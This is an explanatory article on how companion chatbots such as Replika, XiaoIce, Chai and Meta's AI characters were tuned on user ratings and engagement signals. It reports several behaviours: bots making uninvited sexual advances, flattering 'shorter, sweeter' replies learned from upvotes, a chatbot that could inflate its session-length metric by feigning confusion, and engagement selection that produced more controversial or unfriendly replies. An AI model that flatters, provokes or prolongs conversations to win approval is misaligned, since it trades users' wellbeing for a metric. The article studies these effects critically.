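# Companion chatbots trained on user reactions, and the Replika episode

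## What Replika is and how companion apps work

Replika is a chatbot that its maker sells as a continuing friend, partner or confidant rather than as a tool for tasks. Luka, Inc., a San Francisco company, released it to the public in November 2017, and it is one of the oldest companion apps. Users can give any message from the bot a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, and Luka's engineers used those reactions to help decide what the bot would say. In 2022 and early 2023, users complained that the bot made uninvited sexual advances. In February 2023, the Italian data-protection authority ordered Luka to stop processing Italian users' data, and Luka removed erotic chat from the app the same month. Luka's training on user reactions is documented, but its effects are inferred, because no public evidence traces a particular harmful reply to a particular rating.

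People usually open a general assistant such as ChatGPT with a task in mind, and a good answer can shorten the visit. Customers of a companion app pay instead for the conversation itself, and for the expectation that the same character will be there tomorrow and will remember today. According to Jain (2026), in *Strengthening Bonds Or Selling Solitude?*, developers usually take a language model and add sentiment analysis, which guesses the user's mood from the text, and a memory of earlier talks, so that the app can bring up a bad week at work or an anniversary. Replika's chief executive, Klochko (2026), makes the same distinction between tasks and companionship in marketing terms in *AI isn't the problem, it just forgot real life*: "Most AI is built for tasks, not for people."

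When training an assistant, engineers can check its work against something outside the conversation, such as whether the code runs or the sum is right. They have no such check for a companion chatbot's small talk, like "How was your day?", and the user's reaction is the easiest signal to collect.

Replika is among the top tenth of companion apps, which together earned 89 per cent of the market's revenue, according to figures from the analytics firm Appfigures cited by Jain. The same figures put companion apps at more than 220 million downloads by July 2025, with about $221 million in consumer spending.

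### From a memorial to a product

Luka's first bot made restaurant reservations, according to The Week, and the Silicon Valley start-up programme Y Combinator backed the company. Its co-founder, Eugenia Kuyda, had been a journalist in Moscow. In 2015 a car struck and killed Roman Mazurenko, her closest friend and her flatmate in San Francisco. He left some clothes, some neglected social media accounts and thousands of text messages, she recalled in *Replika is building your next friend*, a Masters of Scale podcast interview from late 2024.

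Quartz reported that Kuyda put the messages into a neural network (a program that finds statistical patterns in data) built by Google and combined it with her team's existing chatbot software. The resulting bot answered in Mazurenko's own phrases. Longreads (2016), excerpting Casey Newton's story in The Verge, quoted his mother as saying she was getting to know her son better through it. Luka then added the bot to its existing app, where anyone could talk to it.

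Kuyda says Replika began after people who had never met Mazurenko wrote to the memorial bot about their own lives. She says their openness surprised her and led her to conclude that there was demand for a friend who was always available. This is a founder's account, refined over many retellings, though press coverage from 2016 confirms that the memorial bot existed. Short descriptions of Replika often confuse it with that bot, which imitated Mazurenko. Replika instead gives each user a new character that isn't based on a real person.

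### The app in 2022

The most reliably dated descriptions of the product come from early 2023, just after the complaints. A new user designed an avatar, named it and dressed it from an in-app shop. New York Magazine's *The Man of Your Dreams* reported that users could choose the avatar's appearance, including its age and skin colour. Text messages were free. A subscription of $69.99 a year added voice calls and an augmented-reality view that placed the avatar in the user's room, and lifetime access cost $300.

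Reuters reporter Tong (2023) noted in *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?* that the same annual fee let users designate the bot as their romantic partner. In April 2024, the App Store page for Luka's *Replika* offered a choice of friend, romantic partner or mentor. In an undated reply to a reviewer on that page, the company said it had moved romantic role-play and romantic options into Pro, the paid tier, because they were part of a change in relationship "status". Free users could still chat at any hour.

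Some of the app's features were borrowed from games. Hwb, the Welsh government's education site, describes "quests", in which users earn in-app rewards for tasks such as reading the bot's diary or taking an augmented-reality photograph. eSafety, the Australian online-safety regulator, wrote in January 2025 that the bot's mood depended on what users said to it, how often they wrote and how many gifts or coins they gave it, and that the gifts and coins were in-app purchases.

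How far Luka relied on sex to sell subscriptions is disputed. Artem Rodichev, who worked at Replika for seven years and led its AI work, told Tong that sexting and role-play were part of the business model, and that the company put more emphasis on such material once it saw that this could raise subscriptions. Kuyda denied that Replika lured users with promises of sex. She said the company had briefly advertised "NSFW" ("not safe for work") pictures during a short experiment with "hot selfies", which she did not consider sexual because the avatars were not fully naked. Rodichev's account calls for some caution because he now runs a rival company, but the pricing partly supports it, since users had to pay for romance but not for friendship.

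In the Masters of Scale interview, Kuyda defended subscriptions on ethical grounds, saying that users should pay so that they do not become the product, as they do in businesses funded by advertising. Subscriptions remove one bad incentive, but a company that depends on renewals still earns more from users who cannot bring themselves to leave, whatever the reason.

### The technical terms, through one message

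Suppose a user writes, "Nobody called me today." The replies and numbers below are illustrations, not Replika data.

A **language model** is a program that produces text one word fragment at a time. It takes in the conversation so far as a string of fragments, assigns a probability to every possible next fragment, picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the string and repeats. The same message can therefore get different replies, such as "I'm sorry, that sounds lonely", "You still have me" or "Is there someone you could call?"

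A model that has had only general training, on text such as web pages and books, may continue a user's message as though it were a line from a novel. **Fine-tuning** is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Engineers might collect several thousand exchanges in which a sad message gets a warm answer. Training on them changes the model's numerical weights, making warm answers more likely for every user, even in reply to messages that aren't in the examples. The choice of examples therefore shapes the chatbot's character, and users make much of that choice when engineers select replies that users liked.

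**Reranking** selects a reply from several candidates without changing the model's weights. The app generates the candidates or retrieves them from a stored collection, scores each one, and sends the one with the highest score. The user does not see the others.

The scores can come from a **reward model**, a second model that predicts how well users will receive a reply. Engineers train it on past conversations and users' reactions to them. These reactions may be explicit ratings, such as an upvote (thumbs-up) or downvote (thumbs-down) on a single message. They may also be implicit feedback, meaning signals from what users do, such as replying, staying longer or coming back the next day. If the reward model gives "You still have me" a score of 0.74, "I'm sorry, that sounds lonely" 0.70, and "Is there someone you could call?" 0.52, a reranker sends the first. The score predicts only approval,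 so the reward model can't learn that a user would have been better off phoning his sister unless people tend to upvote that suggestion.

**Reinforcement learning from human feedback**, or RLHF, uses such scores to change the chatbot itself. The chatbot writes a reply, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot's weights to make high-scoring replies more probable. This cycle runs many thousands of times. Engineers usually add a penalty for straying too far from the starting model, because otherwise the chatbot can settle on strange text that the reward model overrates. RLHF is harder to undo than reranking. Engineers can switch off a reranker in an afternoon, and the underlying model is unchanged. After RLHF, the preference for "You still have me" is in the weights, and removing it means going back to an older copy or training again.

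In an **A/B test**, a company randomly assigns half its live users to the current version and half to a new one, then compares a measure such as the upvote ratio, the share of rated messages that received an upvote. Suppose the old version gets 60 per cent and the new one 62 per cent, each with 10,000 rated messages. If the ratings are independent of one another, the standard error of the difference is about 0.7 percentage points, so a two-point difference is unlikely to be luck. The engineers would learn that the new version is better liked on average, but not who liked it. The ratio can rise even when a change upsets a minority of raters, as long as it pleases most of them.

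### How many people use it

Published user numbers for Replika range from 2 million to 42 million, mostly because they measure different things. Nearly all of them come from the company.

The large user numbers for Replika are cumulative sign-ups. Klochko says two million people joined in the first two months after the launch. The total was more than 10 million registered users in a 2021 company talk, more than 30 million in the Masters of Scale interview in late 2024, and over 40 million in Klochko's statement of May 2026. By July 2026 the company claimed more than 42 million on Replika's website. Such a total can hardly fall, since someone who tried the app for one evening in 2018 may still be counted.

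The small numbers are closer to a count of actual users. In March 2023 Tong reported 2 million "total users", of whom 250,000 paid. This figure cannot be total sign-ups, since the company had passed 10 million sign-ups two years earlier. Four months later Kahn (2023), in *Stigma of dating a chatbot will fade, Replika CEO predicts*, gave the same 2 million as "active users", along with 500,000 paying subscribers, and Fortune (2024) repeated both figures in June 2024. None of these reports states how recently a person must have opened the app to count as active, or explains why the number of subscribers doubled between March and July 2023. The increase could reflect real growth or a different way of counting. The German trade guide *KI-Companion-Apps 2026* still put subscriptions at around 500,000 in February 2026, against more than 40 million registered users.

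The user base relevant to the events of 2022 and 2023 was probably a couple of million people, of whom between one in eight and one in four paid. At the list price, 250,000 annual subscriptions would bring in about $17.5 million a year, though some customers had discounts or lifetime plans.

It is less clear who uses Replika than how many people do. New York Magazine reported that half the users were women and that most subscribers chose a romantic relationship status. But Kuyda told Rödder (2026) in *AI Can't Replace a Therapist, But Millions Use It Like One* that, as far as the company knew, only a small number of people used Replika for romance. Both statements could be true, since subscribers are a small part of everyone who has signed up. Kuyda also told Rödder that most users were over 30 and many over 40, but in June 2026 the App Store page still carried an old line from Forbes that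 put the main users between 18 and 25. In the Masters of Scale interview, she described users having a couple of short conversations during the day and usually one long one before sleep, when they are at home alone.

### Replika in late 2026

Dmytro Klochko has run Replika since 2025. Kuyda stepped down as chief executive early that year to found another company, Wabi, and according to Rödder, she remained an adviser to Replika. EconoTimes' *Replika Founder Opens Wabi's AI Assistant for Group Chats* reported that Wabi opened a shared assistant for group chats to the public in October 2026.

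In 2026 Luka released Replika 2.0, which it calls the first full rebuild in the product's history, with more lifelike avatars, real-time video calls and a new memory system. According to Replika's App Store page from June 2026, the bot now also starts check-ins on its own, searches the internet and can draw on other apps that the user connects. The app is rated 18+ on that page, up from 17+ two years earlier.

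In August 2026 Replika still charged for romance. Its help pages listed the Romantic Partner status and "unblurred messages and photos" among the benefits of Pro. The product listing *Replika AI Companion*, checked against the company's site in December 2026, gives yearly prices of $79.99 for the Plus plan and $89.99 for Max, with around 100 messages on the free plan.

That listing also summarises the privacy policy of October 2026, under which outside AI providers generate the bot's replies. Luka's engineers had publicly described a system with its own models and its own use of ratings. That system is therefore at least partly out of use, and their descriptions are evidence about the app during the complaint years rather than the current one.

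## How Replika turned ratings into replies

Luka's engineers described their system in a slide deck from about 2018, a talk in 2021 and a post about safety in 2023. At first the company used reactions mainly to measure how well the chatbot was doing. By 2021 it was also training the chatbot on them. These documents are the company's own account and leave gaps, but together they describe most of the steps between a thumbs-up and a later reply.

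### Stored replies and a quality score

Early versions of Replika generated few of their own replies. Eugenia Kuyda recalled in *Creating Compassionate AI with Replika's Eugenia Kuyda*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast from around February 2023, that the company had about 100,000 prewritten replies, a model that selected which one to send, and many scripts. She said the generative models of the time worked so badly that they might as well have been choosing words at random.

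Replika's slide deck *Building an Emotional conversation with Deep Learning* describes how the parts fitted together. Scripts, which the company called scenarios, ran the conversation as a graph, with rules for moving from one point to the next. At any point a script could call on a retrieval model, which ranked stored replies, or on a small generative model, which wrote a new one. Other programs guessed the user's emotion and checked whether a message meant the same as a known sentence. The slides probably date from 2018. They mention a "Cake mode", and Luka created the public repository for CakeChat, its program for generating replies in a chosen emotional tone, in January of that year, according to Ecosyste.ms' *CakeChat* page.

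The retrieval model turned the user's message and every stored reply into vectors (lists of numbers) and looked for the reply whose vector pointed most nearly the same way as the message's. To train it, the engineers gave it a message $c$, a real reply $r^{+}$ and a wrong reply $r^{-}$, and reduced a "triplet ranking loss", which in its standard form is

$$\max\bigl(0,\; m - \cos(c, r^{+}) + \cos(c, r^{-})\bigr)$$

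Here cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles, and $m$ is a margin that the engineers choose. If $m$ is 0.2, and the real reply scores 0.6 against 0.5 for the wrong one, the loss is 0.1 and training pushes the two scores further apart. Once the real reply leads by at least 0.2, the loss is zero. The formula does not take into account which replies users liked.

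A model that looks for similar text can repeat the user's message back, because the text most similar to a message is the message itself. It might answer "Nobody called me today" with "Nobody called me". Luka's engineers called this echoing. Fedorenko, Smetanin and Rodichev (2017), in *Avoiding Echo-Responses in a Retrieval-Based Conversation System*, reduced it by training on "hard negatives", wrong replies that the model was especially likely to mistake for right ones. According to the slides, the engineers also used the user's own message as a wrong reply, and the combined changes improved one standard ranking score by 40 per cent. They didn't need ratings for this, because they already knew that an echo was a bad answer.

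The engineers relied on users to judge most other aspects of quality. The slides list likes and dislikes as the online quality measure, together with A/B tests of "any model improvements". The engineers credited a retrieval model that took recent dialogue into account with a 10 per cent gain in quality "by users' reactions", and a similar change to the generative model with a 20 per cent gain. They put overall conversation quality at "85% by users' likes", presumably the share of likes among all reactions. So likes could already influence which version of a model Luka kept, even if no model had been trained on them.

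It is unclear whether any had. The company listed its anonymised user logs, with their likes and dislikes, among its datasets. It said that 50 million exchanges from Twitter were for training models from scratch, and that it paid crowd workers for quality checks and a little training data, which it called "pricey", but it didn't say what the logs were for. The logs were valuable. Rodichev said in RE-WORK's *Would you call Siri your friend?*, an interview from about the same time, that the main challenge was data, because a bot that talks like a good friend needs huge numbers of casual chats between friends, and those belonged to companies like Facebook and Google. Replika's users were producing casual conversation every day and marking some of it as good or bad.

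Users rated only a small share of the messages. The slides give a daily average of "millions of messages with thousands reactions", which suggests roughly one rating per thousand messages. The 85 per cent therefore describes only the messages that users rated. About 20 per cent of users at the time were aged 13 to 19, and nothing in the slides suggests that Luka left their reactions out of the score.

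### From GPT-3 to a model trained on upvotes

In 2020 Luka joined the test programme for OpenAI's API, a service that let companies send text to the language model GPT-3 and receive a continuation. Denis Fedorenko described how Luka used it in a 2021 talk in Russian, *Как мы отказались от OpenAI API* ("How we gave up the OpenAI API"). Because GPT-3 wasn't specifically a chatbot, the engineers sent it text laid out like a transcript, with an opening line introducing a dialogue between two people, the conversation so far, and a label for the next speaker. GPT-3 then generated that speaker's line.

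Fedorenko thought the replies were excellent. But Luka had to pay for them, could not access the model for its own experiments, and had to follow OpenAI's terms of use. *From GPT-3 to In-House Intelligence*, a user-made timeline on Time.Graphics, lists OpenAI's limits on adult content and erotic roleplay as a reason for leaving, but it is a weak source, and Fedorenko mentions neither topic in the slides.

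The replacement was GPT-2, an older OpenAI model that anyone could download. Luka fine-tuned it on Twitter dialogues, then measured its upvote ratio online and its perplexity offline. Perplexity is lower when a model gives higher probability to the replies people actually wrote. The team tried versions with 117 million, 345 million and 774 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Fedorenko noted that quality did not always increase with size.

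The next improvement came from the data. Luka had kept the replies that GPT-3 had written for Replika, along with users' upvotes and downvotes on them. Fedorenko concluded on a slide that the team could train on the upvoted replies, which he described as optimising the target metric, the upvote ratio.

Each of these training examples pairs a piece of conversation with the reply that a user liked. The smaller model learns GPT-3's way of writing from these pairs, and because users approved of every reply, it also learns their taste. The method is much simpler than RLHF because it only requires filtering old replies.

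As Fedorenko described the method, the filter leaves both downvoted and unrated replies out of the training set. The model therefore gets many examples of what people liked and none marked as upsetting. Downvoting a cruel message keeps it out of the training set but does not teach the model to avoid cruelty. Luka may have used downvotes in some other way, but Fedorenko did not describe one in the talk.

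Fedorenko concluded that the in-house model surpassed OpenAI's API in quality. *I tell him everything that I do*, an academic study of Replika users by Henriksen, Asadi and colleagues, repeats this as a gain in "dialogue quality and user satisfaction". But the only live measure in the talk is the upvote ratio, and upvotes were also used to select the training examples. The result shows that a model trained on replies users liked produces replies users like, but not whether the conversations were better in any other respect.

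The improvement was probably modest. Fedorenko's charts of the upvote-trained models use a scale from 75 to 85 per cent, so if all the bars fall within it, the best and worst models differ by at most ten points. The Time.Graphics timeline shows positive ratings rising from 71 to 85 per cent during 2021, but these figures may be misread axis labels, since the timeline cites Fedorenko's slides and both numbers are marked on the scales of his charts.

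The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, compared with 175 billion for GPT-3. Luka had to handle 200 requests a second, and the model generated 10 candidate replies for each, or 2,000 a second. To keep up, the engineers changed the number of candidates according to the load, so the app's choice of replies depended partly on how many other people were chatting. They also limited the model's input and output to 100 tokens (word fragments), or roughly 75 English words, so the model by itself could use only the last few messages.

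Fedorenko's slides do not show how the app picked one reply from the ten. In the podcast episode *Artem Rodichev*, the company's former head of AI discussed reranking as a component of the dialogue engine, so a reranker probably made the choice. It is not public whether that reranker was trained on upvotes.

This model, or something close to it, probably wrote many of the replies that users complained about in 2022. Alan D. Thompson, a consultant who keeps notes on language models, listed the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 as Replika's model in February 2022. A year later, Kuyda said on the Cognitive Revolution podcast that the company had gotten all it could out of a small model and was only then replacing it. She planned to move all users to a model with 6 billion parameters and later to one with 20 billion, and to give subscribers one with 175 billion.

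### Flags, moods and curated answers

By 2023, Replika users could flag a message as offensive or meaningless as well as vote on it. *Creating a safe Replika experience*, a company post, described a language model trained on more than 100 million dialogues. The model was originally trained on open web data, and the company had since begun training it on user feedback as well. The company wrote that it used votes and labels to fine-tune the model, but did not explain how. An "offensive" flag might only have removed a reply from the training data, as a downvote apparently did in 2021, or it might have pushed the model away from similar replies.

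At a certain point in a session, the app also asked, "How does this conversation make you feel?" The user could answer happy, neutral or sad. The company wrote that it aggregated and monitored the answers. Each answer covered the whole conversation, so it didn't show which message had helped. In The Cognitive Revolution's *AI Friends, Real Relationships with Eugenia Kuyda*, an interview from about early 2024, Kuyda said the company's main measure was the share of conversations that make people feel better, and that this share had grown "pretty dramatically" in the past year. If so, Luka had moved its official target from the single message to the user's mood. Upvotes were still more convenient for training, because each one applied to a particular reply.

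The company also steered the chatbot in ways that did not depend on approval. A classifier sorted every message from the user or the bot into one of five classes: safe, unsafe, romantic, insult or self-harm. During development, engineers used the classes to filter out harmful or inappropriate candidate replies. In live chat, the app used the class, along with other facts such as the user's relationship with the bot, to choose a suitable answer. A romantic message could therefore get different answers from a "friend" and a "partner". When the classifier detected self-harm, the app retrieved a response from a collection that staff had prepared, instead of letting the language model write one. Replika had used retrieval in 2018, and the company returned to it here, where a mistake would do the most damage.

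According to the post, Luka's team also wrote several hundred sample answers in 2022 on difficult subjects, including racism, violence, sexual abuse and data privacy, and gradually fine-tuned the model on them. The team wanted the bot to stand up for itself more and to stop condoning violence. After A/B tests, the company judged that this worked "reasonably well in short contexts" but admitted that it was not a complete solution.

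Several hundred answers can have more influence than their number suggests, even beside 100 million dialogues, because a model can pick up a manner from a few consistent examples if it gets them late in training, after it has learned to write. If engineers then fine-tune the same model on upvoted replies, and users upvote a different manner, the model can gradually lose the earlier one. No public document shows whether this happened at Luka, though the company conceded in the post that voting could favour likeable replies over accurate ones.

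The best-documented effect of ratings on Replika's style is that its replies were short. When the host of the 2023 interview said they were surprisingly short, Kuyda put this down mostly to "overfitting and training on our own users' feedback a little bit too much", because users "tend to like shorter, sweeter messages". A model overfits when it matches its training data so closely that it does worse elsewhere. Kuyda's explanation is a founder's diagnosis, not a published experiment, but it fits the 2021 method. If brief, affectionate replies get more than their share of upvotes, they take up more than their share of the training set, and the next model writes more of them. She said the company had corrected this in its new models.

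Luka planned to use more feedback. The company wrote that it had already implemented "a version of" RLHF and hoped to let users regenerate a reply, which would show its engineers how people compared several answers to the same message. Kuyda described a more detailed scheme in which users would choose an aim for a conversation, such as feeling less lonely or being challenged, then rate how it had gone and say which messages had contributed. The company was also working on a "Relationship Bond", a score that would reward users for treating the bot kindly and help guide later training. The post contains no results from these plans.

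### One message through the system

The 2021 talk and the 2023 post overlap enough to trace the invented example from earlier from start to finish. A user writes, "Nobody called me today." The classifier labels the message safe, and the app passes it to the language model with whatever recent conversation fits in the input. The model generates up to ten candidate replies, including "You still have me" and "Is there someone you could call?" Filters remove anything unsafe, the app selects "You still have me", and the user gives it a thumbs-up.

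The tap adds the conversation, the reply and the vote to a log, but doesn't change the model at that moment. The nine unsent candidates get no vote, so the log doesn't show whether the user would have preferred one of them.

Later, engineers collect the upvoted records from many users and fine-tune a copy of the model on them. The copy is slightly more likely to reply "You still have me" to messages like this one. If it does better than the old model on upvotes and flags in an A/B test, it replaces the old model, and users cast the next set of votes on its replies.

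A single vote has almost no effect. The model changes in whatever direction the votes have in common. The details of the counting are therefore important, but Luka did not state in either document how many votes went into each round, how often it retrained, or whether someone who voted fifty times a day counted fifty times as much as someone who voted once.

### Personal memory and the shared model

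The Replika app stores information about each user outside the language model. The company's marketing, which suggests that the bot learns from each user individually, is therefore partly accurate. A development copy of the home page says, "The more you talk to Replika, the smarter it becomes," and adds that the bot never forgets what is important to the user.

Suppose a user mentions that his sister is called Anna. The app can save her name and add it to the text the model receives in a later conversation, so that the bot can ask about Anna by name. This doesn't change the model's weights, so if the app deletes the saved name, the bot can no longer use it. In 2018 the company already had programs that recognised statements about the user. Kuyda said that by early 2024, separate language models were running during conversations to extract memories and summarise what had been said.

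Similarly, the settings a user selects, such as relationship status and interests, can change what the bot says to that user without changing the model. After the 2023 updates, users could also choose between versions of the model, but they shared each version with other users. Kuyda told Masters of Scale that Luka introduced a version history so that people could go back to the version they had signed up with.

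Votes, by contrast, went into the shared model. The company wrote in 2023 that it used them to fine-tune "our language model", and none of its technical accounts describes a separate set of weights for each user. The closest thing is a "persona embedding" in the 2018 slides, a vector added as an input to a common network to make the small generative model write in a particular person's style. Storing a separate copy of the model for each user would also have been impractical. At the 16-bit precision that Luka used, a model with 1.5 billion parameters takes up about three gigabytes, so copies for two million users would have filled about six million gigabytes.

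The phrase "teaching your Replika" is therefore misleading, because the documents describe replies shaped by all users' votes combined. A user who upvotes a joke makes jokes of that kind very slightly more likely for everybody. Someone who downvotes every pet name may still receive them because other users like them. Luka may also have stored individual votes and used them to adjust a single user's bot, but no document mentions this.

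Users could easily have believed otherwise, because a chatbot also appears to learn during a conversation. Earlier messages remain in the model's input, and the model tends to continue in the same style, so a user who jokes for a while will get more jokes. This effect doesn't depend on votes, and it ends when the messages drop out of the input.

### The reaction buttons now

On its current help page, Replika still calls feedback on messages the easiest way to teach the bot. Users can press a message to upvote or downvote it, and a longer press adds four more reactions: love, offensive, funny and meaningless. The company says feedback "helps your Replika learn and improve over time", but that users might not notice the difference for a little while. Occasional retraining of a shared model would explain a delay, though it may have another cause.

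Each of the two main buttons combines several judgments. According to the help page, an upvote means that the message made sense and that the user liked it. A downvote can mean that the message made no sense, that the user disliked it, or that "something felt off". An engineer can't tell from a downvote whether the reply was confused or an unwelcome advance. The "offensive" label would make the difference clear, but a user has to hold the message down for longer to find it.

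It is not clear what Luka now does with these reactions. The company says on another help page that Replika combines its own language models, third-party models and scripted dialogue, but does not specify which of these use the feedback. In early 2023, Kuyda praised Replika's "data flywheel", the loop in which more users provide more feedback and so improve the model. By early 2024, she said the idea no longer made sense because the quality of data mattered much more than the amount.

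In late 2024 Kuyda went further and told Masters of Scale that Luka did not train its models on conversations in the app. In the same interview she said that users were constantly giving feedback through conversation and that the company was constantly updating in response. These statements are hard to reconcile with the 2021 method, since fine-tuning on an upvoted reply requires the conversation that led to it. Luka may have dropped that method by then, or Kuyda may have meant something narrower. Votes could still help the company choose between models in an A/B test, or rewrite the instructions it gives them, without entering a training set. The help pages do not say which explanation is right, whether a "love" counts for more than an upvote, or whether anyone at the company looks at messages that users mark as offensive.

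## Other companion apps and the use of engagement as a reward

Other developers besides Luka used feedback from users to shape what their companion chatbots said. They have published more detail about their methods than Luka has, and they generally relied less on ratings than on implicit feedback from users' behaviour. Every conversation produces this implicit feedback without anyone pressing a rating button, and it is more closely tied to revenue than ratings are.

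### SimSimi and XiaoIce

The crudest method is to let users write the replies. SimSimi, a South Korean chatbot from 2002, has a "Teach" function that lets a user enter a phrase and an answer to it. The bot may then give that answer to other people who type the phrase, according to the Irish internet-safety site Webwise. A pupil could enter a classmate's name with an insult, and the next child to type the name might receive it. One malicious entry could therefore do harm, unlike a single vote in Replika, which had almost no effect on the shared model. According to IBTimes UK's *What is SimSimi?*, restrictions on the app took effect in Ireland on 29 March 2017, amid allegations that it enabled cyberbullying.

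In May 2014 Microsoft launched XiaoIce in China, a companion chatbot with the persona of an 18-year-old girl. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2018) wrote in *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* that the target was a statistic called expected conversation-turns per session, the average number of exchanges a user has with the bot in one sitting. The first version averaged 5. By 2016 the average was 23, while conversations between people averaged 9 in the company's own user study.

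The engineers knew that a bot could inflate this measure by repeating "I don't understand, what do you mean?", which can prolong a session. They therefore averaged it over one to six months, by which time bored users would have left. The longer period doesn't correct for users who want to stop but can't, because they raise the long-run average too.

The target also influenced individual replies. XiaoIce picked each reply from several candidates using a ranking model trained on examples labeled from 0 to 2. A 0 meant that the reply was likely to end the conversation, a 1 that it would help keep it going, and a 2 that it was empathetic and likely to drive the conversation. In one published example, the user has a stomach ache. "Have you been drinking hot water?" gets a 1, and "Come and talk to me, just distract yourself" gets a 2. The scale doesn't measure whether the advice is good.

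The longest text conversation in Zhou and colleagues' logs lasted 29 hours and 33 minutes, with 7,151 turns. They presented it as evidence that XiaoIce was building long-term relationships, but they made one concession to users' welfare by setting a 30-minute timeout on sessions "for the sake of the user's health".

### Chai's reward model

Chai is an app where users talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. Its maker, Chai Research, described its training method in March 2023, a month after Luka removed erotic chat from Replika. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the researchers started with GPT-J, an open language model with 6 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on novels and other literature, because ordinary dialogue data had made its replies bland. They then trained a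 reward model to predict whether a user would find a reply engaging.

The labels came from users' behaviour. In the version that worked best, if a conversation contained ten replies from the bot before the user left, the first eight counted as engaging and the last two as unengaging. A second kind of label counted a reply as bad if the user pressed the retry button, which makes the bot produce a different answer. A combined label counted a reply as good only if the user kept talking and did not retry it.

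When a user sends a message, the chatbot generates $N$ candidate replies, usually four, and the app sends the one with the highest predicted chance of being engaging:

$$r^{*} = \arg\max_{r \in \{r_1,\dots,r_N\}} P(y = 1 \mid r, \text{conversation so far})$$

Here $y = 1$ means that the reply received the good label. This is reranking, which the company calls best-of-N sampling. The reward model can be far smaller than the chatbot. In an early test, a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters lengthened conversations by about 9 per cent, while versions built on RoBERTa, another small language model, lengthened them by at most 3 per cent. Each tenfold increase in training examples added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length, and the largest gain was about 70 per cent.

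Chai Research reported on its blog more than 70 million replies a day. Users retried about 20 per cent of them, edited 3 per cent and rated 1 per cent, which gave Chai 14 million retry signals a day but only 700,000 star ratings. The ratings were also less useful. In the paper, 84 per cent of them were the maximum four stars, and a reward model trained to predict four stars had no clear effect on conversation length. A model trained to predict three stars or more increased conversation length by about 10 per cent, perhaps because it was better at avoiding bad replies.

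In the main experiment, which lasted 30 days, Irvine and colleagues assigned separate groups of new users to the plain chatbot or to one of three reward models. They measured retention as the share of new users still active on day 30. The model that predicted only whether the user would continue lengthened conversations the most, by 23.6 per cent, but raised retention by only 12.1 per cent. The model that predicted only retries lengthened conversations by 3.6 per cent and raised retention by 24.7 per cent. The model that used the combined label raised retention by 30.3 per cent, plus or minus 4.5 points. These gains are relative, so if 10 in 100 users stayed with the plain chatbot, about 13 would stay with the combined label.

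The paper is a company preprint with a few results still marked "X%", but its live comparison is better evidence than anything Luka published. It shows that selecting replies on behavioural signals can bring people back, though not why they return. Users may have enjoyed better stories or found it harder to stop. The researchers measured conversation length, retries, ratings and retention, but not users' mood, loneliness or sleep. They also did not report whether the chosen replies were more sexual, flattering or hostile than the rejected ones.

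On one day in October 2022, half of Chai's conversations had ten messages or fewer, but about 1 in 1,000 had more than 5,000. These extremes made the average length unstable, so Irvine and colleagues left conversations of more than 100 messages out of it. The training data, however, contained one example for each reply from the bot. A conversation of 5,000 messages could supply about 2,500 examples, nearly all marked as engaging if the user seldom pressed retry, while a conversation of ten messages supplied about five. Unless Chai corrected for this when it sampled the data, the people who talked most had the most influence on the reward model and were missing from the average used to judge it.

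Some labels were also wrong because free users could send only 70 messages a day. Conversation lengths show a spike at that number. When the limit ended a conversation, the last replies were labelled as if they had made the user stop.

### When the signal changes the bot's manners

The Chai paper does not show what kind of replies an engagement signal selects. Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, tested this on BlenderBot, a research chatbot from Meta. They trained a separate classifier for each signal, using 3.1 million of the bot's messages to the public and the users' answers. BlenderBot then generated 20 candidate replies to each message, and a classifier picked one.

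Crowdworkers compared the chosen replies with BlenderBot's usual ones. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to classify whether each reply was controversial or unfriendly, and its labels matched their own more than 90 per cent of the time.

| Signal used to pick the reply | New reply preferred | Usual reply preferred | Controversial | Unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (usual BlenderBot) | n/a | n/a | 17% | 9% |
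| User answered at all | 32% | 33% | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| User answered with 20 words or more | 43% | 31% | 17% | 12.5% |
| Positive answer of 5 words or more | 38% | 31.5% | 9.5% | 6% |
| Joyful answer of 5 words or more | 36.5% | 27% | 8.5% | 6% |

Selecting for replies that users answered at all produced more controversial and unfriendly replies, and people did not like them any better. Pang and colleagues suggested that the bot might have been provoking users into responding again. Selecting for replies that drew long answers produced replies that crowdworkers clearly preferred even though more of them were unfriendly, so a company that looked only at the preference score would have released that version.

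The samples were small, at 200 replies per version. The rise in controversial replies from 17 to 24.5 per cent is just within what chance could produce, and the differences in unfriendliness are weaker still. The fall to 8.5 per cent with the joy signal is less likely to be due to chance. The researchers also tried to predict how many more messages the user would send in total, but dropped that signal because the classifier was right less than 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

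Joy also has a drawback as a target. A user who has just described a funeral is unlikely to answer joyfully, however kind the bot's reply was, so a kind reply is labeled a failure. Pang and colleagues similarly warned that avoiding controversy might keep a bot from discussing serious matters.

They also cited Chai's paper and warned that engagement measures could have negative consequences. Chai's continuation label resembles their "answered at all" signal, but nobody has published the same check on Chai's replies. The combined label may have removed some of the nastier replies, since users could retry them.

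### What companies have disclosed since 2025

In March 2026 Meta published a longer account of its own practice. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 generations of the model behind the AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta wanted to increase engagement, and used week-long A/B tests to measure its breadth (roughly the share of days on which a user chatted) and depth (how much active users chatted). Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch in July 2024 improved on the version they were tested against, by up to 8.8 per cent in breadth and 19.4 per cent in depth.

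Yet Meta's engineers based the main reward on the judgments of trained annotators rather than users' reactions. The annotators compared pairs of replies and chose the more engaging one. The team also built models to predict whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up, but used them only to help select replies for fine-tuning.

Nie and colleagues thought these predictions were unsafe to use as a direct reward in reinforcement learning, for three reasons. Users often gave a thumbs-up to the final answer but not to an early clarifying question, so the predictor scored wordy answers higher than questions. Users also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common. Finally, the balance of positive and negative reactions differed so much between activities, such as romantic role-play and making images, that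 a predictor could do well from the activity alone, regardless of the reply's quality.

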